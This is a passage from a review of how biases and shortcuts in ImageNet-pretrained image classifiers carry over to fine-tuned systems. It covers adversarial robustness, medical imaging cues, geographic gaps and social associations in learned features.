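| Food | 74.5 / 28.2 | 58.6 / 0.7 | 78.9 / 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 / 57.3 | 78.5 / 0.0 | 95.5 / 1.3 |
| Letters | 100.0 / 99.9 | 59.6 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 2.9 |

Pretraining did more harm than good on CIFAR-10, where it raised ordinary accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and lowered accuracy under attack by 56 points. On pets it raised ordinary accuracy by 29 points, so a developer might reasonably accept the vulnerability to attack. Full fine-tuning was more robust than frozen transfer on every dataset, as it was with the yellow square.

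A drop in robustness doesn't prove that the weakness came from ImageNet, so Zhang and colleagues computed a single perturbation that fools the pretrained network on most pictures. Adding it to pictures from the target datasets clearly lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on those trained from scratch. The perturbation is close to a natural version of the planted square, because it works on the source network and still works after fine-tuning.

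A related test on the letters used a perturbation computed for the fine-tuned network. The perturbation already fooled that network at the start of fine-tuning, before the network could have learned much from the target data.

The size of the gap depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues also tried AutoAttack, a more thorough combination of attacks, with the same limit on the size of the changes. On CIFAR-10, the network trained from scratch scored 18.6%, down from 57.3% under the first attack, and the fine-tuned network scored 0.4%. On flowers, the fine-tuned network did better, scoring 11.4% compared with 3.5% for the network trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues write that the fine-tuned networks did worse on all four additional tests, but those networks did better in 2 of the 28 comparisons. Training from scratch usually gave a more robust network, but some networks trained this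 way still had low accuracy under attack.

Larger backbones passed on less of the weakness. Averaged over the seven datasets, accuracy under attack after full fine-tuning rose from 16.7% with ResNet-18 to 29.6% with Wide ResNet-101-2, a network about eleven times the size. The weakness also tended to be worse for target pictures that looked less like ImageNet, such as the letters and the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs.

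Changing the source training helped much more than changing the size. When the ResNet-18 backbone was trained on adversarial images during ImageNet pretraining, the fine-tuned network scored 66.1% under attack on CIFAR-10 and kept its ordinary accuracy. But when the task was recognising car models, ordinary accuracy fell from 81.3% to 61.9%. Zhang and colleagues reached 88.6% under attack on CIFAR-10 by also penalising features that change sharply when the image changes slightly.

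Perturbations like these almost never occur by chance, so the inherited weakness matters mostly where somebody has a reason to fool the system. Because the ImageNet weights are public, an attacker could compute a perturbation on the backbone without seeing the finished system.

### Birds that only training from scratch gets right

Ordinary photographs can also reveal an inherited weakness, if a network trained from scratch classifies them correctly and a fine-tuned one doesn't. In *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, Yang, Huang and Wei looked for such photographs in CUB, a collection covering 200 bird species. These made up 3.08% of the test pictures with fine-tuning and 2.74% with Bi-tuning, a more elaborate form of fine-tuning.

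Not all of that 3.08% is inherited bias, since two networks trained from scratch with different random weights would also disagree on some pictures. The reverse case, where only the fine-tuned network is right, is probably much more common, because pretraining adds so much accuracy when target data is scarce.

Yang and colleagues suggest two causes and illustrate them with altered photographs. One is that ImageNet's broad classes don't require a network to learn some fine details. When the researchers blurred everything in a picture except the bird's neck and tail, only the network trained from scratch still identified the species. The fine-tuned network matched the dark neck to pictures of birds with colourful necks, which suggests its features for necks were poor.

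The other cause is a misleading link in the source data. When Yang and colleagues left only a bird's head and tail visible, all the networks named the species correctly. When they also revealed a patch with a bird feeder, the frozen and fine-tuned networks got it wrong, while the network trained from scratch did not change its answer. Yang and colleagues attribute the errors to another ImageNet bird class in which heads and feeders often appear together. Their explanation is plausible, but it concerns a single photograph, and they support it with examples rather than a count of such errors.

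Their remedy, Concept-Tuning, has a part for each cause. With ResNet-50, accuracy on the birds was 82.9% with neither part, 84.9% with the part that improves neglected details, 84.2% with the part that weakens misleading links, and 85.0% with both. If the two parts work as intended, weakening the misleading links added almost no accuracy once the details had improved. On photographs of skin lesions, the full method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning (86.0% against 86.1%).

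The tests on birds and skin lesions were matched tests. Yang and colleagues also ran a shifted test on DomainNet, which contains six kinds of image, including photographs, paintings and sketches. They trained on five kinds and tested on the sixth, repeating this until each kind had been left out once. Their method raised average accuracy only slightly, from 45.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 46.7%.

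### Later tests, mostly on transformers

Few researchers have tried to replicate the experiments on planted and natural cues. According to the review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), most studies of bias transfer concern language, and the exception in vision is the work of Salman and colleagues. The review omits Wang and Russakovsky, who also studied bias transfer in vision, but the literature on images is small.

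In the closest recent extension, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for inherited text detectors in a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides its attention among many units called heads, each of which weights some image patches more than others. Their network, ViT-Base/16, has 144 heads and came pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K is drawn.

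One head stood out because, on a chest X-ray with letters in the top left corner, it put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch there. An even spread over the 196 patches would give each about 0.5%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then ran the head on 200 X-rays. In 123 of them, patches in that corner got on average more than twice as much attention as patches in the middle, where the lungs are. When they painted over the corner with realistic tissue, attention to the lungs rose by about half in those 123 images and hardly changed in the rest. A plain grey square in the corner drew even more of the head's attention than the letters had, so the head probably responds to any kind of contrast rather than to writing specifically.

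Muhumuza and Kalenzi then fine-tuned all 12 layers on X-rays, and the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images (98.4%). DenseNet-121's text detectors also survived fine-tuning on chest X-rays. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the behaviour persisted because the text helps to predict disease in the training data. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning barely changed the network, since they used only 200 images and a very low learning rate, which was even lower in the earlier layers.

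It's also unclear whether the head affects any diagnosis. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched it off in a similar transformer already fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays, the diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head favoured the corner and 5.2% of the others. With two more heads switched off, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that the network stores the same information about the text in many other places, and that tests of its answers can't detect the problem. But the results are equally consistent with the head having little influence on the diagnosis. A more direct test would be to paint over the text and see whether the diagnosis changes, the reverse of Salman and colleagues' experiment, in which they added their square.

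*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* gives less reason for concern. Its fine-tuned networks relied on position slightly less than networks trained from scratch, and pretraining improved accuracy most on the datasets with the strongest position bias. Pretraining may therefore help a network most where a cue of this kind would otherwise do the most harm.

*From Global to Local* (2025) compared pretrained CLIP networks with different amounts of social bias, before and after adaptation to tasks such as captioning images and answering questions about them. It found no consistent relation between the bias of a pretrained network and the bias of the system built on it. Similarly, in the yellow square experiment, the number of marked dogs in the source data didn't predict the new classifier's sensitivity to the square. With CLIP, part of the reason seems to be that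 adaptation makes the features of different pretrained networks more alike. Choosing the least biased of several CLIP backbones may therefore do little to reduce bias in the finished system.

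## Medical images

Developers of medical systems routinely start from ImageNet weights, although X-rays look very different from ImageNet's photographs. An ImageNet picture usually has one obvious subject, while chest X-rays all show the same organs, and the only sign of disease may be a faint white patch in one lung. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) pointed out this mismatch when the practice had already spread to many medical specialties. By then, eye disease research that relied on ImageNet weights had led to approval from the US Food and Drug Administration and to clinical use.

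Developers of medical imaging systems use ImageNet-pretrained networks mainly because medical images are scarce. As *From Cats to CTs* explains, a typical medical dataset covers hundreds or thousands of people. Someone has to remove the patients' details, including any that appear on the scans, and specialists have to label the images. Some labels also depend on later tests, because the image alone isn't enough for a diagnosis.

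### How much the photographs help

Raghu and colleagues found that ImageNet weights add little accuracy when medical images are plentiful. They trained networks on about 250,000 photographs of the retina to detect damage caused by diabetes. ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.964 from scratch and 0.967 with ImageNet weights. A simple network about one twentieth the size reached 0.958 either way. On about 223,000 chest X-rays, ImageNet weights improved results for some conditions and slightly worsened them for others.

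The gain was larger with fewer images, but much of it had little to do with the features the network had learned from photographs. With 5,000 retinal images, ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's AUC from 0.922 to 0.946, while one of the smaller networks reached 0.936 from scratch. With 10,000 images, ResNet-50 scored 0.933 from scratch and 0.948 with ImageNet weights. Raghu and colleagues then started it from random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the pretrained ones. These weights contained no learned features, but the AUC still rose to 0.944, about three quarters of the gain from pretraining.

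They also compared each layer's responses before and after fine-tuning, and found clear reuse of ImageNet features only in the lowest two stages of the network, which respond to edges and other fine patterns. This suggests that a medical network would mostly inherit biases about fine detail rather than whole objects. But the text detectors that Bykov and colleagues found in DenseNet-121 survived fine-tuning on chest X-rays. The lowest layer of ResNet-50 changed little even when it started from random weights, so a pattern can persist there without being useful to the new task.

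### A collection of scans to replace the photographs

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2022) built RadImageNet, a medical alternative to ImageNet-1K of about the same size. Its 1.35 million images come from 131,872 patients at one outpatient radiology facility and are sorted under 165 labels. The collection consists of CT scans (cross-sections of the body computed from many X-ray measurements), magnetic resonance images (MRI) and ultrasound images, with no ordinary X-rays.

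Mei and colleagues reported a higher AUC than with ImageNet weights on all eight medical tasks they tried, with gains of 0.9 to 9.4 percentage points. Each gain is an average over 24 combinations of architecture and training settings, including some that left most of the backbone frozen, so a developer who used only the best setting might see a smaller gain. For four tasks, the 95% confidence interval around the gain includes zero.

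Later comparisons mostly favoured ImageNet. Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023), in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 on seven medical datasets, and the ImageNet weights tended to do better. In *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?* (Kršul, Vičević and colleagues, 2026), ImageNet weights gave the best average score in 12 of 15 combinations of architecture and task. RadImageNet weights failed badly in some combinations, including DenseNet-121 on brain MRI, where nine of ten runs failed. ResNet-50 with RadImageNet weights did well on the same task, so the problem was probably in adapting the DenseNet-121 weights.

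RadImageNet may have an advantage over ImageNet when the backbone stays frozen. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI Contrast Dose* (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the features of several pretrained networks, and the ResNet-50 pretrained on RadImageNet beat the one pretrained on ImageNet on all four datasets.

These are all matched tests, which can't reveal a shortcut. In the 2023 comparison, networks that started from the two sources made similar predictions after fine-tuning, but their internal features differed, and fine-tuning widened the difference. Two networks that agree on ordinary scans could therefore disagree when a cue no longer predicts the diagnosis.

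### Tying a cue to the diagnosis

In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte and colleagues tested that possibility. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet or RadImageNet and fine-tuned them on medical images in which a chosen cue was correlated with the disease. They then tested the networks on images in which that correlation was reversed.

Juodelyte and colleagues used four cues. The first was a tag, a short piece of text near the upper left of the image, like the markers that hospitals add to scans. The second was denoising, a filter that removed the finest detail, and the third was noise, a faint grain like the one that appears when a detector receives few X-rays. They made both effects too weak for people to see. The fourth cue was the patient's gender, which they tied to the disease by choosing which patients to include.

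The tag, denoising and noise were applied to two sets of images for detecting lung masses, one of X-rays and one of CT scans. Gender was tested as a cue in detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, on X-rays. In separate runs, 0%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased training images had the cue. In the shifted test, every healthy image had the cue.

ImageNet and RadImageNet weights gave comparable AUCs on the matched test. These rose as the link between cue and disease grew stronger, but fell on the shifted test. With the tag on CT scans, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for ImageNet and to 0.22 for RadImageNet. With denoising, it fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet.

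At 0.02, the ImageNet network ranked the scans almost entirely by the tag. The RadImageNet network also ranked most pairs of diseased and healthy scans in the wrong order, except with denoising, when it still ranked more than half of them correctly.

The starting values for denoising presumably come from networks trained without the cue. Even so, the ImageNet network scored 0.70 when the healthy test scans were denoised, compared with 0.84 when they carried a tag. Denoising apparently pushed its scores for healthy scans towards disease, though it could not have learned this from the medical training images. A response left over from pretraining that the new training never corrected would produce this pattern, though Juodelyte and colleagues don't discuss it.

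Gender is the most realistic of the four cues, because it varies from patient to patient as a real cue would. The gap between the two sources was smaller for gender but statistically significant. Juodelyte and colleagues appear to put the gap at 0.12 on average, although their wording could also mean that it was 0.12 smaller than with the other cues. They report similar results for four CNN architectures.

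### What the comparison leaves open

The most important qualification is that, on the CT scans, networks that started from random weights did about as badly on the shifted test as those that started from ImageNet. If ImageNet pretraining had made networks especially prone to relying on tags, the networks trained from scratch should have done better. A more natural reading is that RadImageNet partly protected against a shortcut that almost any network would have learned from the small dataset.

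On the X-rays, networks trained from scratch seemed robust because they tended to classify every image as healthy; only 30% of the images showed a mass. A network that responds to neither the cue nor the disease isn't a useful comparison, so the CT result is more informative.

Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that the network pretrained on ImageNet learned to use letters, for instance to recognise computer keyboards, whereas letters on RadImageNet's scans aren't consistently associated with any label. The second half of this explanation can't be entirely right, because a network that ignored letters would not have fallen to 0.22. The researchers didn't measure how strongly either backbone responded to the tag before fine-tuning, which would have tested the idea directly.

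On CT scans, the network pretrained on RadImageNet relied on noise less than the one pretrained on ImageNet. On X-rays, both relied on it heavily. Noise appears as streaks on CT scans and as independent specks on X-rays. RadImageNet contains CT scans but no X-rays, so the network pretrained on it may never have learned to ignore the specks. When Juodelyte and colleagues made both classes noisy and tied only the amount of noise to the disease, both networks relied on it less, probably because a difference in amount is harder to detect than the presence of noise.

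Networks with RadImageNet weights also trained for longer, averaging 141 passes through the data compared with 72 for those with ImageNet weights. Training stopped once results on held-out development images no longer improved. The RadImageNet networks may simply have been slower to learn new patterns, useful or not, at the very low learning rate that every network used.

The datasets were deliberately small to resemble those used in clinical research. The X-ray task for lung masses had 248 images for development and 83 for testing, about 25 of which showed a mass. The CT task had 500 for development and 1,710 for testing, so its results are less likely to depend on a few unusual scans.

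There is also separate evidence that RadImageNet features aren't robust in general. In the 2026 comparison of frozen features, RadImageNet came last or nearly last on a measure of how stable features stay when an image's brightness changes. The brightness changes aren't tied to a diagnosis, so this doesn't test for shortcuts, but it shows that features that resist one kind of change may not resist another.

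### Editing the source images

ImageNet and RadImageNet differ in subject, colour, number of classes and how people labelled them, so comparing them can't identify which difference matters. *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2024) tested one candidate, the amount of fine detail, by changing the source images.

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Slow waves (low spatial frequencies) make up broad shading, and fast waves (high frequencies) make up fine detail. For example, the row of pixel values 10, 14, 10, 14 is a constant 12 plus a wave that alternates between −2 and +2. A filter that removes high frequencies would return 12, 12, 12, 12. Noise adds fast waves to an image, and denoising removes them.

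The spectrum of an image describes how strong the waves are at each frequency. If F is the Fourier transform, which gives the strength and position of every wave, ω is the frequency and φ is the direction in which the wave runs, Lu and colleagues compute

PSD(ω) = ∫ |F(ω cos φ, ω sin φ)| dφ,

where the integral covers all directions from 0 to 2π. They apply the same formula to a network by calculating how much the error would change with each pixel and treating the resulting map as an image. Its spectrum shows whether the network is more sensitive to broad shading or to fine detail.

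A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while one pretrained on RadImageNet was more sensitive to low frequencies. Fine-tuning shifted both networks towards higher frequencies, but most of the difference between them remained. This fits the finding in *Transfusion* that the lowest layers change least during fine-tuning.

The target tasks were to tell malignant from benign findings on CT scans and injured from healthy knee ligaments on MRI. Each task had 375 training images. Lu and colleagues correlated noise with malignancy in the CT scans and denoising with injury in the MRI scans, then applied the same alteration to every benign or healthy image in the shifted tests. Both alterations mainly affect middle and high frequencies. Both networks did well on tests that matched the training data, but on the shifted tests the ImageNet network did poorly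 and the RadImageNet network did better.

So far this is only a correlation between a network's sensitivity and its shortcuts. Lu and colleagues then edited RadImageNet so that all frequencies were equally strong, by dividing each wave by its own strength:

edited image = F⁻¹(F / |F|),

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. They rescaled the result to keep the original average brightness and contrast. A network pretrained on the edited scans responded more to high frequencies and learned the shortcut during fine-tuning. They also made the opposite change to ImageNet, removing the fine detail from its photographs. The network pretrained on the blurred photographs was about as resistant to the shortcuts as the original RadImageNet network, and sometimes more so.

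Editing RadImageNet gives stronger causal evidence than comparing two datasets because the experimenters chose what to change. The edited version has the same patients, labels and number of images as the original, so none of those can explain why the network lost its resistance. The ImageNet result also shows that a source dataset doesn't have to be medical to give a network this kind of resistance.

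The results of the ImageNet edit are harder to interpret. Many of the 1,000 classes look alike without fine detail, so Lu and colleagues merged them into three: living things, artefacts and everything else. The change in robustness could have come from the blurring, the coarser labels or both. Editing might also have changed how well each backbone detected disease, and a network that detects disease poorly may rely more on the cue. The chart of edited networks covers only the shifted test, so it can't rule this out.

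A backbone trained on blurred photographs might also miss signs of disease that are themselves high-frequency detail, such as the tiny red dots of early eye damage from diabetes. Lu and colleagues leave applying the method to tags or gender for future work.

### Classifying X-rays without the lungs

In *Source Matters* and the spectral experiments, the researchers chose the cues. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) instead looked for cues already present in medical images by hiding the part a doctor would examine.

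The researchers used about 93,000 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with labels for five conditions. They started with a DenseNet-121 with ImageNet weights and trained only its last block of layers and its head. They trained separate versions on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out and on images showing only the lungs. The masks followed either the outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them.

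Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the whole rectangle missing still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, every version reached between 0.85 and 0.93 when tested on the kind of image it was trained on. A network trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs.

Sourget and colleagues showed masked X-rays to a radiology resident with five years of experience, who couldn't do the same. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which remained visible because the mask had followed the outline of the lungs.

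The blacked-out images contain some legitimate evidence, such as the heart or fluid at the edge of the mask, as well as information about the patient and the type of examination. To estimate how much the latter could explain, Sourget and colleagues predicted each condition from only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray. These predictions had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. For pneumonia, the images without lungs clearly held more information than those three facts, though nobody could identify the extra information.

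Whatever the networks used on PadChest didn't work on images from an American collection. On full images from that collection, the networks trained on images with the rectangle containing the lungs removed scored between 0.52 and 0.58, and those trained on full images scored between 0.56 and 0.72. Both groups scored much higher on PadChest.

A test that hides part of the image can miss a shortcut inside the region that matters. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of the eye, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. A network trained without the disc did little better than guessing, and one trained on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, which seems reasonable. But when they slightly enlarged the visible area in only one class, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network seemed to rely on the apparent size of the disc, which isn't a sign of glaucoma by itself.

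*Mask of truth* shows that networks pretrained on ImageNet use unexpected parts of medical images. It can't show that ImageNet is the reason, because every network in the study was pretrained on it.

### Scanners and magnetic fields

The same limit applies to *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025), but its results help explain why some cues become shortcuts and others don't. The task was to decide whether a slice of a breast MRI contains a tumour. Won and colleagues examined more than 100 facts about the patients and scans. For each usable fact, they arranged the training images so that slices with tumours all had one value and slices without tumours had another. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights.

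| What went with the tumour in training | Matched test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (400 patients) | 75 | 77 |
| Type of surgery | 70 | 74 |
| Ethnicity | 85 | 72 |
| Menopause | 85 | 71 |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99 | 52 |
| Image upside down or not | 100 | 52 |

Each of these facts predicted the label perfectly in training, but only the magnet and the orientation came to dominate the network's answers. Ethnicity and menopause had smaller effects, presumably because they are harder to detect in a slice of breast tissue. People can't tell by eye which of the two magnets produced an image, so a developer wouldn't notice the cue by looking through the training images. Magnet strength affects noise and sharpness across the whole image, and ImageNet networks were especially sensitive to those properties in the spectral experiments.

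A vision transformer with ImageNet weights did almost the same, with 99% and 55% for the magnet. Won and colleagues repeated the magnet and orientation experiments ten times with different patients and got similar results. They didn't train a network from scratch or from medical weights, so a network without ImageNet pretraining might have failed in the same way.

### Foundation models trained on medical images

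Some newer backbones, often called foundation models, are trained on very large collections of medical images and are meant to serve many tasks. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) argues that these models need fewer labelled images and usually perform better but don't solve the problem of shortcuts. A better backbone may even make a shortcut easier to learn, since its features can represent a chest drain as well as a diseased lung.

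The chest drain is the standard example of a natural shortcut in medicine. Doctors insert one to treat a pneumothorax, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse, so many X-rays labelled with the condition show a patient already being treated. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier DenseNet-121 that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

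Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, which was trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They froze its ResNet-50 and fitted 17 linear classifiers, one after each of its 16 blocks and one at the end. For pneumothorax, the final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without, a much smaller gap than the earlier network's.

They nevertheless found signs of a shortcut. From the 13th block onwards, the classifiers were more confident about healthy patients with drains than about those without. Confidence means distance from a probability of 0.5 in either direction, so the result doesn't prove that drains raised the score for disease. A program assigned the drain labels for healthy patients. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of the images and found that three marked as having no drain did have one.

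The new classifiers also trained on X-rays in which drains were correlated with the disease. They could therefore have learned any shortcut from the target data, with MedCLIP supplying only the features that made it possible. Without the same test on an ImageNet ResNet-50, we can't say whether medical pretraining made the network more or less likely to rely on drains.

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) distinguishes the information a network contains from the information it uses. A network that can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, for example, may not use race in its diagnosis. The method fits one linear head for the diagnosis and another for a suspected cue, such as race, using the same features, then measures how closely their weights agree. If both heads have large weights on the same features, the diagnosis probably depends on the cue.

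Low agreement is less conclusive, because separate features can carry the same information. Suppose feature 1 responds to drains and feature 2 to the tape that holds a drain in place. A head that uses only feature 1 and a head that uses only feature 2 have no weights in common, but their scores are correlated. The shifted tests avoid this problem because they change the cue in the image and check whether the diagnosis changes.

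### From the laboratory to patients

A network that recognises a pneumothorax by the chest drain used to treat it would do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses this example to argue that shortcuts are a risk to patient safety.

The experiments on tags, noise, magnets and masked lungs support that concern, but they were laboratory tests on stored images. The most dramatic results came from cues that the researchers had tied to the disease in every training case and then completely reversed. Such complete reversals are rare in hospitals. None of the experiments followed patients or recorded what doctors did with a network's answer.

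To document harm, a study would have to show that a system in clinical use gave a wrong answer because of a cue, that a doctor acted on the answer, and that the patient was worse off as a result. To attribute the harm to ImageNet, it would also need evidence that the same system, built from other weights, would have answered correctly. *Source Matters* comes closest to testing this, and its networks trained from scratch failed on CT scans about as badly as those built on ImageNet.

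## People, places and the effect of new training data

A dataset can bias a network through what it leaves out. If nearly all the grooms in ImageNet wore Western suits, a network could recognise the class by the suit and learn little about how grooms dress elsewhere. A network adapted from this one may have the same gap, but its developer can choose new training pictures that fill it. Salman and colleagues disagree with Wang and Russakovsky about how well that works.

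### Where ImageNet's photographs come from

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) used web addresses and other text to estimate which countries ImageNet's photographs came from. It examined the full 2011 collection of 14 million images, not the 1,000-class subset. Of the photographs with a usable location, about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China, although ImageNet's builders had repeated their searches in Chinese. These figures are rough because many photographs had no usable location.

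To test a classifier trained on ImageNet, researchers asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from communities the workers identified with. The classifier gave the correct class a much lower probability on these pictures than on the standard test photographs, and often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour.

When Shankar and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the network's answer, the maps highlighted the face rather than the clothes in every case they examined. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that the network mistook decorated clothing for metal links. The workers relied on web search, which itself uses image classifiers, so the pictures that are hardest for classifiers to recognise may be missing from the test. If so, the test could understate the problem.

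### Household objects in different countries

Dollar Street is a collection of 38,479 photographs of household items from 63 countries, labelled with each household's income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone* used it to test commercial image-recognition services. The services were about 15 to 20 percentage points less accurate on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso than on items from the United States. The test doesn't show how much of this difference came from ImageNet, because it covered the finished products and not their training data.

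For *GeoDE* (2023), Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues commissioned new photographs instead of searching the web. More than 4,500 paid workers supplied 61,940 pictures, divided about evenly among six world regions, of 40 kinds of object such as stoves, spices and houses. Each picture cost $1.08, not counting the researchers' time.

A classifier trained on 38,353 ImageNet photographs of the same objects was right on 69.9% of the pictures from Europe and 62.7% of those from Africa. CLIP was more accurate everywhere but had a similar gap, scoring 85.8% for Europe and 78.7% for Africa.

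Only the new head of the ImageNet classifier was trained on ImageNet. Its frozen backbone had been trained on PASS, a separate collection of unlabelled web images, so the classifier's regional gap could come from ImageNet, PASS or both. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried fine-tuning an ImageNet backbone and training from scratch, and the results didn't change significantly.

Next, the researchers replaced 29,820 of the ImageNet photographs with GeoDE pictures, which would cost about $32,000 at $1.08 each. Average accuracy on GeoDE's test pictures rose from 66.9% to 87.8%. Accuracy on the European pictures also rose by 20 points, so much of the gain came from training on pictures taken in the same way as the test pictures. But the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3.

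Dollar Street is a better test because other photographers took its pictures. New training pictures raised average accuracy on it from 60% to 69% across 13 kinds of object, even though the backbone stayed the same. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures but fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins.

### Associations in the features

Other researchers have looked for social stereotypes in the features themselves. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR, and iGPT, which learns to predict an image's next pixel from the earlier ones. Both networks were trained on ImageNet without its labels.

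Their method adapts a test from psychology that measures how quickly people pair ideas, such as "female" with "family". The version for networks needs four sets of pictures. In one test, X contains men, Y contains women, A contains career scenes such as offices, and B contains family scenes. For the features w of one person's picture, the association is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B,

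where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive s(w) means that the person's picture is closer to the career scenes than to the family scenes. The effect size compares the two groups of people:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

For example, if the men's pictures average 0.05, the women's average −0.03, and the standard deviation is 0.10, then d = 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. To check whether chance could explain the result, the test reshuffles the people between X and Y many times and counts how often the reshuffled difference is larger than the real one.

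The table gives some of the effect sizes. A positive number matches the stereotype in the first column, and an asterisk marks results with a p-value below 0.1, the loosest threshold that Steed and Caliskan used.

| Association tested | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86* | 1.38* |
| Light skin with pleasant scenes, dark skin with unpleasant ones | 1.26* | −0.19 |
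| Thin people with pleasant scenes, fat people with unpleasant ones | 1.67* | −0.30 |
| European Americans with pleasant scenes, African Americans with unpleasant ones | −0.62 | −0.57 |

At least one network showed a significant association in 8 of the 15 tests that copied existing human or machine tests. Chance can't easily explain the overall pattern. Running 15 tests on each of two networks gives 30 results, and about three should have p-values below 0.1 by luck, but 13 did.

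Individual results are less reliable, because some tests used very few pictures. The test in the last row of the table used six pictures of each group and showed no significant association. When Steed and Caliskan compared 40 pictures of White people with 40 of Black people, iGPT's effect size was 1.16 in the direction of the stereotype. They caution that a positive result applies only to the pictures in the test unless those pictures represent the wider group well.

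An untrained network would be a useful control. Pictures of people with darker skin might resemble gloomy scenes only because both are dark, and not because of anything the network learned from ImageNet. Steed and Caliskan tried to limit such effects by collecting several pictures for each idea and choosing plain backgrounds where they could.

### Why a biased feature may not bias a decision

The association test uses the whole list of features, while a new head can give each feature a different weight. Suppose a network has two features, one that is high for men and for offices and another that is high for spectacles. A head that detects spectacles with weights of 0 and 3 doesn't use the first feature, so its scores don't depend on gender, even though the test would still find the association. If the weights were 1 and 3, a man without spectacles would score higher than a woman without them.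 Full fine-tuning can also change the features themselves.

The association test can also miss a problem. It found very little significant bias in the features iGPT uses to predict pixels. But Steed and Caliskan also gave iGPT ten artificial portraits cropped below the neck and had it complete each one eight times. It put women in a bikini or low-cut top in 52.5% of their completions, while 7.5% of the men were shirtless or in low-cut tops and 42.5% wore suits or other work clothes. Ten faces are too few to estimate a rate, but the difference between women and men is large.

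*A Study on the Distribution of Social Biases* (2022) extended the work on social associations to more networks trained without labels. Wang and Russakovsky point out that it did not measure bias on a new task, which would require adapting the networks and comparing their mistakes.

### Faces and a backbone trained on gender

Wang and Russakovsky made that comparison with ResNet-50. They trained one network to tell men from women in the CelebA portraits, so that its features would respond strongly to gender. As controls, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then used 1,024 portraits to fine-tune every layer of each network to recognise 11 other attributes.

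Bias was measured as the difference in false positive rates between two groups. Suppose a classifier looks for bags under the eyes, and we test it on 100 women and 100 men who don't have them. If it wrongly reports bags in 10 of the women and 56 of the men, the false positive rates are 0.10 and 0.56, and the difference is 0.46.

The gender-trained backbone produced a larger gap than all three controls for 4 of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags. For the other seven, its gap was no larger than that of the most biased control. This is clear evidence that the new system inherited bias, but the backbone was designed to be biased and was trained on the same collection of faces as the new task. An ordinary ImageNet backbone would probably respond less to gender.

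Three conditions made inheritance more likely. One was a strong correlation between gender and the attribute in the target data, which Wang and Russakovsky measured as

correlation level = (women with the attribute) / (all people with the attribute).

If 800 of 1,000 people with blond hair are women, the level is 80%. In a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, a level of 50% would mean that blond hair and gender are uncorrelated.

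Inheritance was also more likely when the attribute was harder for a network to detect than gender. To measure this, the researchers trained a network on pictures where gender and the attribute always went together, then tested it on pictures with every combination in equal numbers. They counted the cue that the network recognised better in the test as the easier one to detect. Spectacles are easy to detect, while a slightly open mouth is harder to detect than gender.

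A regression across the 11 attributes linked both correlation and salience to greater inheritance of bias. The estimated effects were 2.19 for correlation (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for salience (0.27 to 2.34), but the intervals are wide, so the size of each effect is very uncertain.

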